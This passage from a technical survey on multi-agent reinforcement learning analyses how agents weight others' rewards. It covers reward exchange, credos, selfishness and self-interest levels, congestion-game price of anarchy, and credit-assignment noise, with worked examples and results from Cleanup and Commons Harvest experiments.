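For two agents, all four settings describe the same preferences. At the one-lane aisle, robot 1 can drive in, which earns it 5 and the other robot 1, or wait, which earns each robot 4. Under the reward exchange, driving in is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and waiting is worth 4. With α = 2/3 the values are 5.67 and 6.67, and with the angle they are 4.71 and 5.55. Driving in is worth 85% as much as waiting each time, so only the scale changes. This leaves the best policy the same, but it can affect a learning algorithm whose step size suits a different scale.

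With ten agents, the four settings are no longer equivalent. To hold w at 2/3, the agents would have to keep only a seventh of their rewards, give the average reward a weight of 0.95, or use an angle of about 80.5°. A coefficient from a two-player game is therefore of little use for a larger group until it has been converted.

Coefficients from different papers can also run in opposite directions. A higher s makes an agent more selfish, while a higher α, λ or θ makes it more cooperative. The meaning of w also varies between papers. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* uses it for the strength of the penalty for missing the target.

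The coefficient's effect also depends on the units of reward. If robot 2's designer doubles all of robot 2's rewards without changing the task, robot 1 gives twice as much weight to the same deliveries, even though its coefficient has not changed.

### Different weights for different agents

An agent may care more about some agents than about others. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, study agents that belong to teams within a larger population, which they call the system. An agent's credo is a list of three weights, ψ, φ and ω, that add up to 1:

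u_i = ψ × r_i + φ × (average reward of i's team) + ω × (average reward of the system).

Both averages include the agent's own reward, so ψ understates the total weight on that reward. If six robots form three teams of two and each robot has the credo ⟨0.2, 0.5, 0.3⟩, a robot's own reward has a weight of 0.2 + 0.5/2 + 0.3/6 = 0.5. Its teammate's reward has a weight of 0.5/2 + 0.3/6 = 0.3, and each outsider's has a weight of 0.3/6 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives w = 0.6 for the teammate and w = 0.1 for each outsider. If there are only two agents and they form one team, the two averages are the same, so any credo with ψ = 0.2 gives w = 2/3.

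The credo ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ is a hard case for the definition because the agent has w = 1 towards its team and w = 0 towards everyone else. It is fully cooperative if "the group" means its team. If the group is the whole population, the agent is between selfish and fully cooperative, but no single w describes it.

An average weight would hide the difference between how the agent treats teammates and outsiders. Suppose the agent has two teammates and two outsiders, so that its average weight on others is 0.5. It will give up 1 to give a teammate 1.5, but it will not give up 1 to give an outsider 3. An agent with w = 0.5 towards everyone would refuse the first trade and accept the second, because it values the first gift at 0.75 and the second at 1.5.

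The team-minded agent is therefore more clearly described as fully cooperative within its team and selfish towards outsiders. It depends on its teammates as any fully cooperative agent does, but social dilemmas remain between teams. If two such teams play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, each acts like one selfish player and defects.

### Private preferences

Agents that share a task may still disagree about how to do it. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compare them to musicians who each have their own taste but have to please one audience. Agent k maximises

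u_k = α_k × R_e + (1 − α_k) × R_k,

where R_e is the task reward that all agents share and R_k rewards the agent for acting in the way it prefers. Durugkar and colleagues work backwards to get R_k: they start with a policy that the agent likes and infer a reward that would lead to it.

This formula resembles mixing with the sum, and *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* cites Durugkar and colleagues as the source for its mixture of selfish and social rewards. However, R_e does not include R_k. The agents share a goal without caring about each other's private rewards, so no w corresponds to α. For example, a musician with α = 0.5 cares about the audience and their own taste, but not about whether the other musicians enjoy what they are playing.

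Durugkar and colleagues derive how large α has to be for an agent to stick with the best joint action for the task while the others play their parts. If switching would raise the agent's private reward by g and lower the task reward by l, the agent stays as long as

α > g / (g + l).

With g = 2 and l = 6, it needs α above 0.25. If the designer doubles the scale of the private reward, g becomes 4 and the threshold rises to 0.4. α is therefore a poor measure of an agent's commitment to the task unless the scales of both rewards are known. An agent with α below 1 can still do what is best for the task, and in Durugkar and colleagues' experiments, some mixtures of the two rewards led to better task performance than α = 1.

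### Fairness, reciprocity and mixed groups

An agent that dislikes unequal rewards may share generously, but it has a different objective from a semi-cooperative agent. A simple version of inequity aversion for two agents is

u_1 = r_1 − k × |r_1 − r_2|.

With k = 0.4, an agent that is ahead maximises 0.6 × r_1 + 0.4 × r_2, which is equivalent to having w = 2/3. When it is behind, it maximises 1.4 × r_1 − 0.4 × r_2, so its weight on the other agent's reward is negative. If it can choose between 4 for each agent and 4 for itself with 10 for its partner, it takes the equal split, while an agent with a fixed w = 2/3 prefers its partner to have 10. Some versions penalise an agent only for being ahead or only for being behind. In one version described by Willis and colleagues, agents lose reward for earning less than average, which gives them a motive to punish those who profit from selfish behaviour.

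A conditional cooperator changes its weight depending on its partner. In the simplest case it switches between full cooperation and defection. Baumann proposes a gradual version, in which an agent estimates its partner's weight on others and adopts roughly the same weight. It can base the estimate on the partner's actions or on its own rewards, which should be higher if the partner is more cooperative. It can also add a small bonus to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. At the one-lane aisle, an agent that estimates its partner's weight at 0.3 drives in, but with a bonus of 0.1 it waits.

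At any given moment, Baumann's agent is semi-cooperative with some value of w, but it behaves differently from an agent with a fixed w when a partner stops helping. An agent with a fixed w = 2/3 keeps waiting at the aisle for a robot that never waits for it, while Baumann's agent, whose w changes gradually, soon drives in. Baumann left experiments with this idea to future work.

A group can also be partly cooperative even if none of its agents is semi-cooperative. If two thirds of the robots have w = 1 and the rest have w = 0, the average is 2/3. A third of these robots drive into the aisle, whereas all of them would wait if each had w = 2/3. But if helping requires a weight of 0.8, two thirds of the mixed group still help, and no robot does in the group where all have w = 2/3. Buckman and colleagues vary the proportion of prosocial drivers among egoistic ones. Unlike the angle, which describes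 one driver, this proportion describes the traffic as a whole.

### When a selfish agent helps

Selfish agents often help each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents do half the work of turning over a stack, and the selfish wolves in Wolfpack can learn to hunt together because a joint capture earns each of them more. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player may cooperate because its partner would otherwise defect in the next round. But all of these agents have w = 0, so they are not semi-cooperative.

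The difference shows when helping no longer benefits the helper. If both players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, a selfish player defects in that round because its partner has no later chance to respond. Willis and colleagues point out that the same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with w = 0.8 cooperates even in the last round, because it values mutual cooperation at 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 and defecting against a cooperator at only 5.

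But an agent with w = 0.5 values mutual cooperation at only 4.5, so it defects against a cooperator just as a selfish agent would. A single game may therefore not distinguish the two. A better test is to give the agent many chances to help another agent by giving up some of its own reward, with nothing in return. If the agent acts on its objective and helps exactly when the other gains more than 1.5 times what the helper gives up, its weight is 1/1.5 = 2/3.

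Reward exchange is a borderline case because each agent tries only to maximise its own reward after the transfers. If two agents keep 60% of their rewards and give the rest to each other, each acts as if it gave the other's original reward a weight of 2/3. It will accept a loss in its own original reward when the other gains enough, so both agents meet the definition of semi-cooperative while the contract lasts. If the contract ends and they adapt to the new rewards, w returns to 0.

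## How much reward sharing a group needs

At the one-lane aisle, robot 1 waits once w exceeds one third. Many games have a threshold like this, and its size measures how far apart individual and group interests are. A game in which agents cooperate at w = 0.1 is easier to fix than one in which they cooperate only once w reaches 0.9.

### The prisoner's dilemma as w increases

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that maximises its own reward plus w times the other's values the four outcomes as follows:

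| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w > 1 + w, which means w > 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better if 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. If both agents have the same w and neither chooses at random, the equilibria are:

| w | What the agents do | Original rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
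| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |

In the middle range, two agents with identical preferences end up with very different rewards. At w = 0.5, the cooperating agent keeps cooperating because defecting would raise its own reward by 1 but lower its partner's by 4, which counts as 2. The other agent keeps defecting because cooperating would lower its own reward by 2 and raise its partner's by 3, which counts as only 1.5. Compared with two selfish agents, the pair's total reward rises from 2 to 5, but the cooperating agent earns less, which a designer who tracks only the group reward would miss.

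The middle range also has an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random, each cooperating with probability (4w − 1)/(w + 1). The agents earn the same reward on average, but their total depends heavily on w, rising from about 2.9 at w = 0.3 to about 5.1 at w = 0.5.

Some prisoner's dilemmas have no range of w in which one agent exploits the other. With payoffs T, R, P and S, cooperating is the better reply to a defector when w > (P − S)/(T − P), and to a cooperator when w > (T − R)/(R − S). If T is 4 instead of 5, both thresholds are 1/3, and the agents switch directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as w rises past 1/3.

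### Three measures of the gap

The price of anarchy is the best possible group reward divided by the group reward in the worst Nash equilibrium. For two selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma it is 6/2 = 3. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and it is also 3 here because selfish agents have only one equilibrium.

Both ratios measure how much a group loses, but they don't show how to prevent the loss. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proposes a measure that does. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α for which adding α times the group reward to each agent's own reward makes some group optimum a Nash equilibrium. Each agent then gives weight 1 + α to its own reward and α to every other agent's, so w = α/(1 + α).

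To calculate the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer take each deviation from the optimum that would profit a single agent and divide the agent's gain by the group's loss. They call this ratio the appeal factor. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that deviates from mutual cooperation gains 2 while the group's total falls by 1, so the appeal factor is 2. No other deviation is profitable, so the selfishness level is also 2, which corresponds to w = 2/3.

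The size of the loss from selfish play doesn't determine how much reward sharing is needed to prevent it. If mutual defection pays 0.1 each instead of 1, the price of anarchy rises from 3 to 30, but the selfishness level stays at 2 because the incentive to leave mutual cooperation hasn't changed. If the temptation payoff T is 4 instead of 5, the price stays at 3 and the level falls to 0.5. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any price above 1. The price also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to every original payoff lowers the price from 3 to about 1.18 but leaves the level at 2.

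Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep in a reward exchange while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that keeps a share s prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 > 5s, and with a defector if 5(1 − s) > 1. The first condition is stricter, so the self-interest level is 3/5, and w is again 2/3.

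The selfishness level and the self-interest level can differ because Apt and Schäfer require only that the optimum is one of the equilibria. In Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 3 from hares. If both hunt hares, they earn 1 each. The selfishness level is 0 because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium for selfish hunters, although hunting hares is one too. The self-interest level requires each hunter to prefer the stag whatever the other does. This happens only if w exceeds 1/2, which gives a self-interest level of 2/3.

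| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 4 |
| Price of stability | 3 | 1 |
| Selfishness level | 2 | 0 |
| Self-interest level | 3/5 | 2/3 |

The selfishness level is enough if the agents can agree on an equilibrium and trust each other to keep to it. An agent that doubts whether its partner will keep to it needs the stricter condition.

Both levels are thresholds for reaching the exact optimum, so they can make a game look more difficult than it is. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. An infinite level means that no w below 1 is enough. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 1 minus their total output. Selfish firms earn 89% of the maximum joint profit, and firms with w = 0.5 earn 98%. The firms produce slightly too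 much whenever w is below 1, but the lost profit becomes very small well before w reaches 1.

### Group size and unequal sharing

The price of anarchy can stay the same while cooperation becomes harder to achieve. In the public goods game, each agent decides how much money to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies the money by c and divides it equally among the n agents. Apt and Schäfer's formula for the selfishness level implies that all agents contribute everything only if w is at least (n − c)/(c(n − 1)).

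With c = 1.5 and two agents, a contribution of 1 returns 0.75 to the contributor and 0.75 to its partner, so w must be at least 1/3 for contributing to be worthwhile. With ten agents, the contributor gets back only 0.15 and the others share 1.35, so w must be at least 0.63. The price of anarchy is 1.5 in both cases. In a reward exchange, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still having a reason to contribute falls from 75% with two agents to 15% with ten.

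The opposite happens if cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by a fixed amount and raises every other agent's reward by a fixed amount. Each act of cooperation then produces a greater total gain in a larger group, so agents need a smaller weight.

Sharing equally with everyone can also be wasteful, because it can give agents a stake in rewards they cannot affect. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, each of which either takes 1 for itself or gives 3 to the next agent. If every agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally between the other two, each receives (1 − s)/2 of its neighbour's reward. An agent then cooperates if 3(1 − s)/2 > s, so it can keep at most 60%. If each agent instead shares only with the agent that can help it, the condition is 3(1 − s) > s, and it can keep up to 75%. In both cases, an agent needs w = 1/3 towards the neighbour it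 can help.

Willis and colleagues look for the reward-sharing arrangement that maximises the smallest share of its own reward that any agent keeps. This share is the general self-interest level. They report that it stays stable in larger groups if agents mainly affect a few neighbours, but approaches zero if each agent affects more and more others as the group grows. The best-connected agent may limit the level for the whole group.

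These levels don't show whether agents would agree to share. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma only agent 1 shares, giving part of its reward to agent 2. Agent 1 receives nothing back, so it still defects. If agent 2 receives more than a quarter of agent 1's reward, it prefers to cooperate even though agent 1 defects. At 26%, agent 1 ends up with 3.7 and agent 2 with 1.3, so both do better than under mutual defection. Agent 1 also does better than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to want a contract in which both share 40%.

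If w is part of an agent's own objective, the agent receives no transfer to make up for the original reward it gives up. A fully cooperative agent that meets a selfish one in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates and earns 0, while the selfish one earns 5. The agents reach the best total only if both exceed the threshold of 2/3.

### Estimating the level by training agents

In a Markov game, nobody can list all the policies, and it is often unclear which ones count as cooperating. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* therefore estimates the level by experiment. It counts a group as fully cooperative if it earns about as much in total as agents trained on the group reward. The estimate is the largest share that agents can keep while still reaching that total. The method has four steps:

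1. Train selfish agents, starting with one agent alone and adding the others gradually. The agents can then learn how the environment works before they face a full group.
2. Introduce reward exchange and continue to train the same agents, lowering the share that each one keeps in steps.
3. Repeat the training from several random starting points and average the group rewards for each share.
4. Find the share with the best average, then choose the largest share whose average is not significantly worse.

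The researchers used five starting points and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each stage lasted 18 million steps. The shares corresponded to nine values of w, from 0.05 to 1.

Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, because they have already learned to exploit a shared resource and must change. If every run still ends in cooperation, a group with that much reward sharing is unlikely to get stuck in selfish behaviour.

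The three environments come from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they pick. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, and an empty patch never recovers. Groups with two to four selfish agents preserved the patches in all five runs. Groups with five or more stripped them, because each agent bore only a small part of the loss from overharvesting.

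In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean, which earns no reward by itself.

The group rewards for the most informative shares were:

| Share kept | w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
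| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, the reward nearly doubles between w = 1/3 and w = 0.4, so the estimated self-interest level is at least 0.29 and below 0.33. In Clean Up, the estimate is at least 0.25 and below 0.29, so agents need a w between 0.4 and 0.5. In both games, agents can reach full cooperation while giving their own reward at least twice the weight of anyone else's.

In recordings from Clean Up before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After the exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards. The group did better while this agent's original reward was zero, as in the middle range of the prisoner's dilemma, but here the exchange compensated the agent.

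In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, five agents can eat several kinds of mushroom. A red one gives the eater 1, a green one gives the whole group 2 to share, and a blue one gives the other four agents 3 to share. The game is not a social dilemma, although it looks like one, so it has no self-interest level. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. When policies that ate more green mushrooms were mixed with more selfish ones, the total was highest with one selfish agent. Most agents also earned more for themselves with the cooperative policies. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat them too.

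### What the estimates depend on

In Externality Mushrooms, a failure of the learning algorithm can also be mistaken for a conflict of interest. When selfish agents trained in a full group from the start, they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. Training with PPO had not led them to a long-term benefit that even a selfish agent would want. They learned to obtain it only when the researchers added agents gradually.

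The estimate also depends on the agents' starting point. A second experiment began with agents that had trained alone and so had not learned to exploit others. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, these agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, though they learned more slowly. The estimate is therefore closer to the amount of sharing needed to get selfish agents to start cooperating than to the minimum at which cooperation is possible.

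The standard for full cooperation also comes from training, so it can fall well short of the best possible result. In Commons Harvest, seven agents together never earned as much as one agent did alone. Even the agents trained on the group reward would have earned more in total if six of them had stood in a corner and the seventh had used the single-agent policy. The estimate is therefore the amount of reward sharing at which agents reach the best result the algorithm found for a group.

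Finally, chance can strongly affect results from only five runs. In Clean Up, the comparison between a share of 0.29 and the best share gave a p-value of 0.06. The researchers rejected 0.29 because their cut-off was 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, they would have accepted it, and the two games would have had the same estimate. The results are good evidence that partial sharing was enough in both games, but weak evidence that Clean Up needs more of it than Commons Harvest.

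### When concern for others makes the worst case worse

In the prisoner's dilemma, a higher w never lowers the total in the worst equilibrium. This is not true of all games. In a congestion game, agents choose from resources such as roads, and each resource becomes slower as more agents use it. The game is linear if the delay grows in proportion to the number of users, apart from a fixed amount. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, restate a bound that Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010. If all agents have the same w between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is

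(5 + 4w)/(2 + w).

Agents here minimise costs, so the price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 2.8 at w = 0.5 and 3 at w = 1.

Chen and colleagues give a game that reaches this bound. For w = 0.5, it can describe three robots in a warehouse with three main aisles and three side aisles. Crossing a main aisle takes 1.5 minutes times the number of robots in it, and crossing a side aisle takes 1 minute times the number of robots in it. Each robot has a short route through one main aisle and one side aisle, and the short routes don't overlap. If all robots take their short routes, each needs 2.5 minutes, for a total of 7.5. Each robot also has a long route through two main aisles and one side aisle. If all robots take their long routes, each main aisle has two robots in it and each side aisle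 has one, so each robot needs 7 minutes, for a total of 21.

Suppose all three robots are on the long routes and one considers switching. Its short route leads through a main aisle with two robots and a side aisle with one. Switching would save it half a minute and delay the others by one minute in total. A selfish robot switches, and the other two then have reason to follow. A robot with w above 0.5 stays, and so do its partners, because each faces the same choice. If no robot chooses at random, the best outcome is the only equilibrium for selfish robots. Robots with w = 0.5 or more, including fully cooperative ones, can also get stuck on the long routes, where the total travel time is almost three times as long.

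The selfishness level of this game is 0 because the best outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish robots. A designer who raises w as a precaution introduces a trap.

Chen and colleagues explain that one agent's change of plan can affect many others, so an agent that cares about them keeps its current plan in more situations. This can also add better equilibria. For linear congestion games, they show that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + w), so the best equilibrium is always optimal at w = 1.

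The trap can be much worse when agents split a fixed cost. Suppose two agents share a charging station that costs K, while another station would cost 1. An agent that leaves alone saves K/2 − 1, but its partner pays K/2 more. The agent therefore stays if w × K/2 ≥ K/2 − 1, or K ≤ 2/(1 − w). Selfish agents (w = 0) can get stuck at a station that costs up to twice as much as the other one, agents with w = 0.9 at one that costs up to 20 times as much, and fully cooperative agents (w = 1) at one of any price. Both agents would pay less if they left together, but neither has a reason to leave alone.

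In other games, concern for others improves even the worst equilibrium:

| Type of game | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games in general | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| The same, but each agent picks one resource from a common set | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Linear congestion games with countless tiny agents | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Sharing fixed costs among n agents | n | 2n | No limit |

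The third row is closer to heavy traffic, where one car barely affects a road. The gains in the second row require that agents don't choose at random. If agents can randomize, the price can come arbitrarily close to 2 or exceed it at any w.

All these numbers describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class, so they don't predict what a particular group will do. The three robots, for example, would do well at any w if they started on their short routes. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism tends to help or harm.

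The bounds also assume that all agents have the same w. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) lets each agent weight every other agent differently, as long as no one counts for more than the agent itself. The price of anarchy in linear congestion games can then reach 17/3, or about 5.7, even if every weight is either 0 or 1 and all concern is mutual. If concern is not mutual, some groups of three agents have no equilibrium unless they choose at random.

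## Why sharing all rewards can slow learning

In the congestion games, concern for others could trap agents even if they knew every reward exactly. Agents that learn by trial and error have a further problem when w = 1, because sharing every reward makes credit assignment harder. They can therefore earn a lower group reward than agents with a smaller w, even if the designer cares only about the group reward.

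### How noise grows with w

Suppose ten robots each receive a reward that varies randomly around its average with a variance of 1, and the variations are independent of each other. Multiplying a reward by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add up. With N agents, therefore,

variance of u_i = 1 + (N − 1)w².

For ten robots, the variance is 1 at w = 0, 3.25 at w = 0.5 and 10 at w = 1.

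Now suppose robot 1 compares two routes, one of which raises its own reward by 0.5 on average and makes no difference to the other robots. Averaging over n tries divides the variance by n. For the gap between the routes' average rewards to be twice its standard error, the robot has to try each route 8 × variance / 0.5² times, which is 32 times at w = 0, 104 times at w = 0.5 and 320 times at w = 1. A fully cooperative robot therefore needs ten times as many tries as a selfish one to find the better route, even though that route is the same for both.

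Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, make a similar calculation for policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that seems to raise the return. In a fully cooperative team, the adjustment to agent i's policy depends on a sum with one term per agent. Each term estimates how i's action affected that agent's future rewards. The true effect on most agents may be zero, but their terms still add estimation error to the sum.

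Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the variance grows roughly linearly with team size, which is correct if the errors are independent. If the errors all rise and fall together, the variance grows with the square of the team size, and ten robots with w = 1 have a variance of 100 instead of 10. Sharing can also reduce noise. When two robots race for one parcel, each robot's reward is uncertain, but their total is always one parcel.

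### When sharing makes an effect easier to detect

The route example favours selfish agents because the choice of route affects nobody else. If an action also affects the other robots, a higher w increases the signal as well as the noise. The table shows how often one of ten robots has to try each of two actions when one action raises its own reward by 0.5 and also changes the reward of every other robot:

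| Effect on each other robot | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 104 | 320 |
| +0.25 | 32 | 10 | 11 |
| −0.15 | Learns the wrong action | 849 | 111 |

If an action changes the agent's own reward by d and each other agent's by h, it changes u_i by d + (N − 1)wh. When d and h are both positive, this change is easiest to detect at w = h/d. In the second row, h/d is 0.5, but w = 1 is almost as good.

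The third row is a social dilemma, because the robot gains 0.5 while the other nine lose 1.35 in total. A selfish robot quickly learns to take the harmful action. At w = 0.5 the robot prefers the action that is better for the group, but its own gain almost cancels the loss to the others, so it needs 849 tries to detect the difference. A fully cooperative robot needs only 111. Noise is therefore a reason to lower w for actions that mainly affect the agent itself, but a poor reason where individual and group interests conflict, and the agent has to use the same w for both.

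### Larger teams

Sharing can also help agents discover useful actions that earn nothing by themselves. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example in which visiting one location earns no reward but makes a reward available at another. An agent on its own gets nothing for the first visit and may never learn its value. In a team that shares rewards equally, the agent sometimes receives a reward for that visit because a teammate happens to be collecting one at the same moment. This is more likely with more teammates.

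But each agent also has less influence on the average reward in a larger team. The researchers prove that the information an agent's actions carry about the team's reward approaches zero as the team grows. This fits the noise calculation, because in a team of n, an agent's effect on the average reward shrinks as 1/n, while independent noise in the average shrinks only as 1/√n.

They tested the trade-off in several environments, with all the agents on one team. In a version of the two-location game with two extra, worthless locations, a single agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 67%. Larger teams earned a smaller share than the team of two and visited the unrewarded location more often than they should have.

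In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the most. In a team of four, two agents cleaned different halves of the river while the other two picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them covered the same stretch. Each environment had only one team, so adding teammates also made the environment more crowded. The experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of sharing rewards from the effect of having more agents.

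### Aligned and sensitive rewards

From 1999 onwards, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer analysed how to give each agent a private reward that serves the group. They looked for two properties:

- Alignment: an agent's action raises its private reward exactly when it raises the group reward. They call such a reward "factored".
- Sensitivity: the private reward depends much more on the agent's own actions than on those of others. They call this "learnability", and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes it as how easily a learner can discern the "echo" of its own behaviour.

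The group reward is perfectly aligned with the group's goal, but it often changes little in response to one agent's actions. Lowering w gives more weight to the agent's own reward, which is often sensitive to those actions but may not be aligned with the group's goal.

A difference reward aims at both. It compares the group reward G with what G would have been if agent i had taken some fixed default action c while everyone else did the same as before:

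D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c, a_−i).

Here a_i is agent i's action and a_−i denotes all other agents' actions. The second term does not depend on a_i, so changing a_i changes D_i by exactly as much as it changes G, which makes the reward aligned. It is usually more sensitive too, because anything the agent cannot influence appears in both terms and cancels. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* describes this as a signal-to-noise ratio, where D_i has the same signal as G but typically much less noise.

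If eight robots elsewhere in the warehouse earn X in total, the group in the one-lane aisle example earns 5 + 1 + X when robot 1 drives in and 4 + 4 + X when it waits. In the default, robot 1 stays parked and earns 0 while robot 2 passes through and earns 4, so the group earns 4 + X. Subtracting this default gives robot 1 a difference reward of 2 for driving in and 4 for waiting. Waiting is better by 2, as it is for the group, and the reward doesn't depend on X. With w = 0.5 instead, waiting is better by only 0.5, and robot 1's reward includes half of X, so it still fluctuates with X.

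Wolpert and Tumer called this version the Wonderful Life Utility because it compares the world with and without the agent's contribution. Their Aristocrat Utility subtracts the average of G over the agent's possible actions instead of using a single default. COMA's baseline has the same form but uses a critic's estimates. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the Aristocrat version is more sensitive, but the Wonderful Life version is still usually far better than giving everyone the group reward. The paper also notes that agents generally can't all have rewards that are both aligned and entirely free of noise from others. In the aisle, for instance, the value of waiting depends on what robot 2 does.

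The idea is still in use, and Thakar is extending it to agents with several objectives. Its main difficulty is that the designer must know what the group would have earned otherwise. A simulator can replay a single step with a different action, but that action may also change later steps. The designer then needs either many more simulations or a learned estimate, which adds its own errors.

### Partial sharing in Cleanup

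The clearest evidence that a smaller w can raise the group reward comes from Radke and colleagues' experiments with credos, the three weights on self, team and population. They put six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two, and trained each agent with its own copy of PPO. They tried 21 credos, varying the weights in steps of 0.2, and repeated each experiment eight times.

| Weights on self, team and everyone | w towards teammate | w towards outsiders | Mean reward per agent |
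|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (full sharing) | 1 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that put 20% of the weight on their own reward and 80% on the average reward of all six agents earned 33% more than agents that shared all rewards, and selfish agents earned the least. The first group's w of 0.4 is close to the level at which agents began to cooperate fully in the Clean Up experiments on self-interest levels.

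Full sharing led to a poor division of labour. In a typical run, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples, about 700 each. With the 20% weight on their own reward, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. Radke and colleagues explain that the surplus cleaners already received so much reward from the two pickers that they had little incentive to learn to pick apples.

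A perfectly informed agent with w = 1 would still have switched, because switching raised the total. Radke and colleagues suggest that the learning agent didn't switch because credit assignment becomes harder as more agents share rewards. The noise formula supports this. For six agents with independent noise, the variance of u_i is 6 at w = 1 and 1.8 at w = 0.4, so an agent with w = 0.4 needs about a third as many tries to detect the value of picking an apple. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not measure the noise in Cleanup.

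The example of two cleaners and four pickers also comes from a single run. If four pickers collected 600 apples each, the mean across all six agents would be about 400, well above the reported 305.5. The other runs probably did worse on average, so the new division of labour may be less reliable than this one suggests.

Partial sharing had no such advantage in the researchers' other environment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams. Fully cooperative agents learned to cooperate with everyone, which gives the highest possible group reward. Helping took a single action, and agents didn't have to divide up roles. So the number of agents sharing a reward is not enough to predict whether full sharing will fail.

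In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) later let agents learn such weights during training.

### Private preferences that teach the task

In tests by Durugkar and colleagues, mixtures of task reward and private preference could also beat the shared reward alone, but probably for a different reason.

In one task, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around. The shared reward, given only at the end of an episode, was +1 for a capture or −1 if the prey was still free after 100 steps. Three of the four available preferences came from existing strategies that can catch the prey, and the fourth was to move at random. In an automated search over 34 training runs, the predators did best with weights of only 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35 on the shared reward. With these weights, they caught the prey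 in about 18 steps on average, less than half the time the strongest baseline took.

In the other task, four agents each chose one of 12 notes and had to form valid sequences of chords. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations were valid chords. The best mixture, with weights of 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49 on the shared reward, scored more than three times as high as the shared reward alone.

These gains are weak evidence for a smaller w, because the private rewards guided the predators toward useful behavior. A predator rewarded at every step for acting like a competent hunter has much more to learn from than one that only finds out at the end whether the team succeeded. Agents can benefit from this guidance without discounting each other's rewards.

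Advice can't be the whole explanation, though. Even when all the predators preferred random moves, an intermediate mixture of private preferences and shared reward did better than the shared reward alone, although every mixture did worse than it did with useful preferences. Perhaps the random preferences encouraged exploration. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the gains, since it implies that private preferences can at best do no harm.

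### Packet routing

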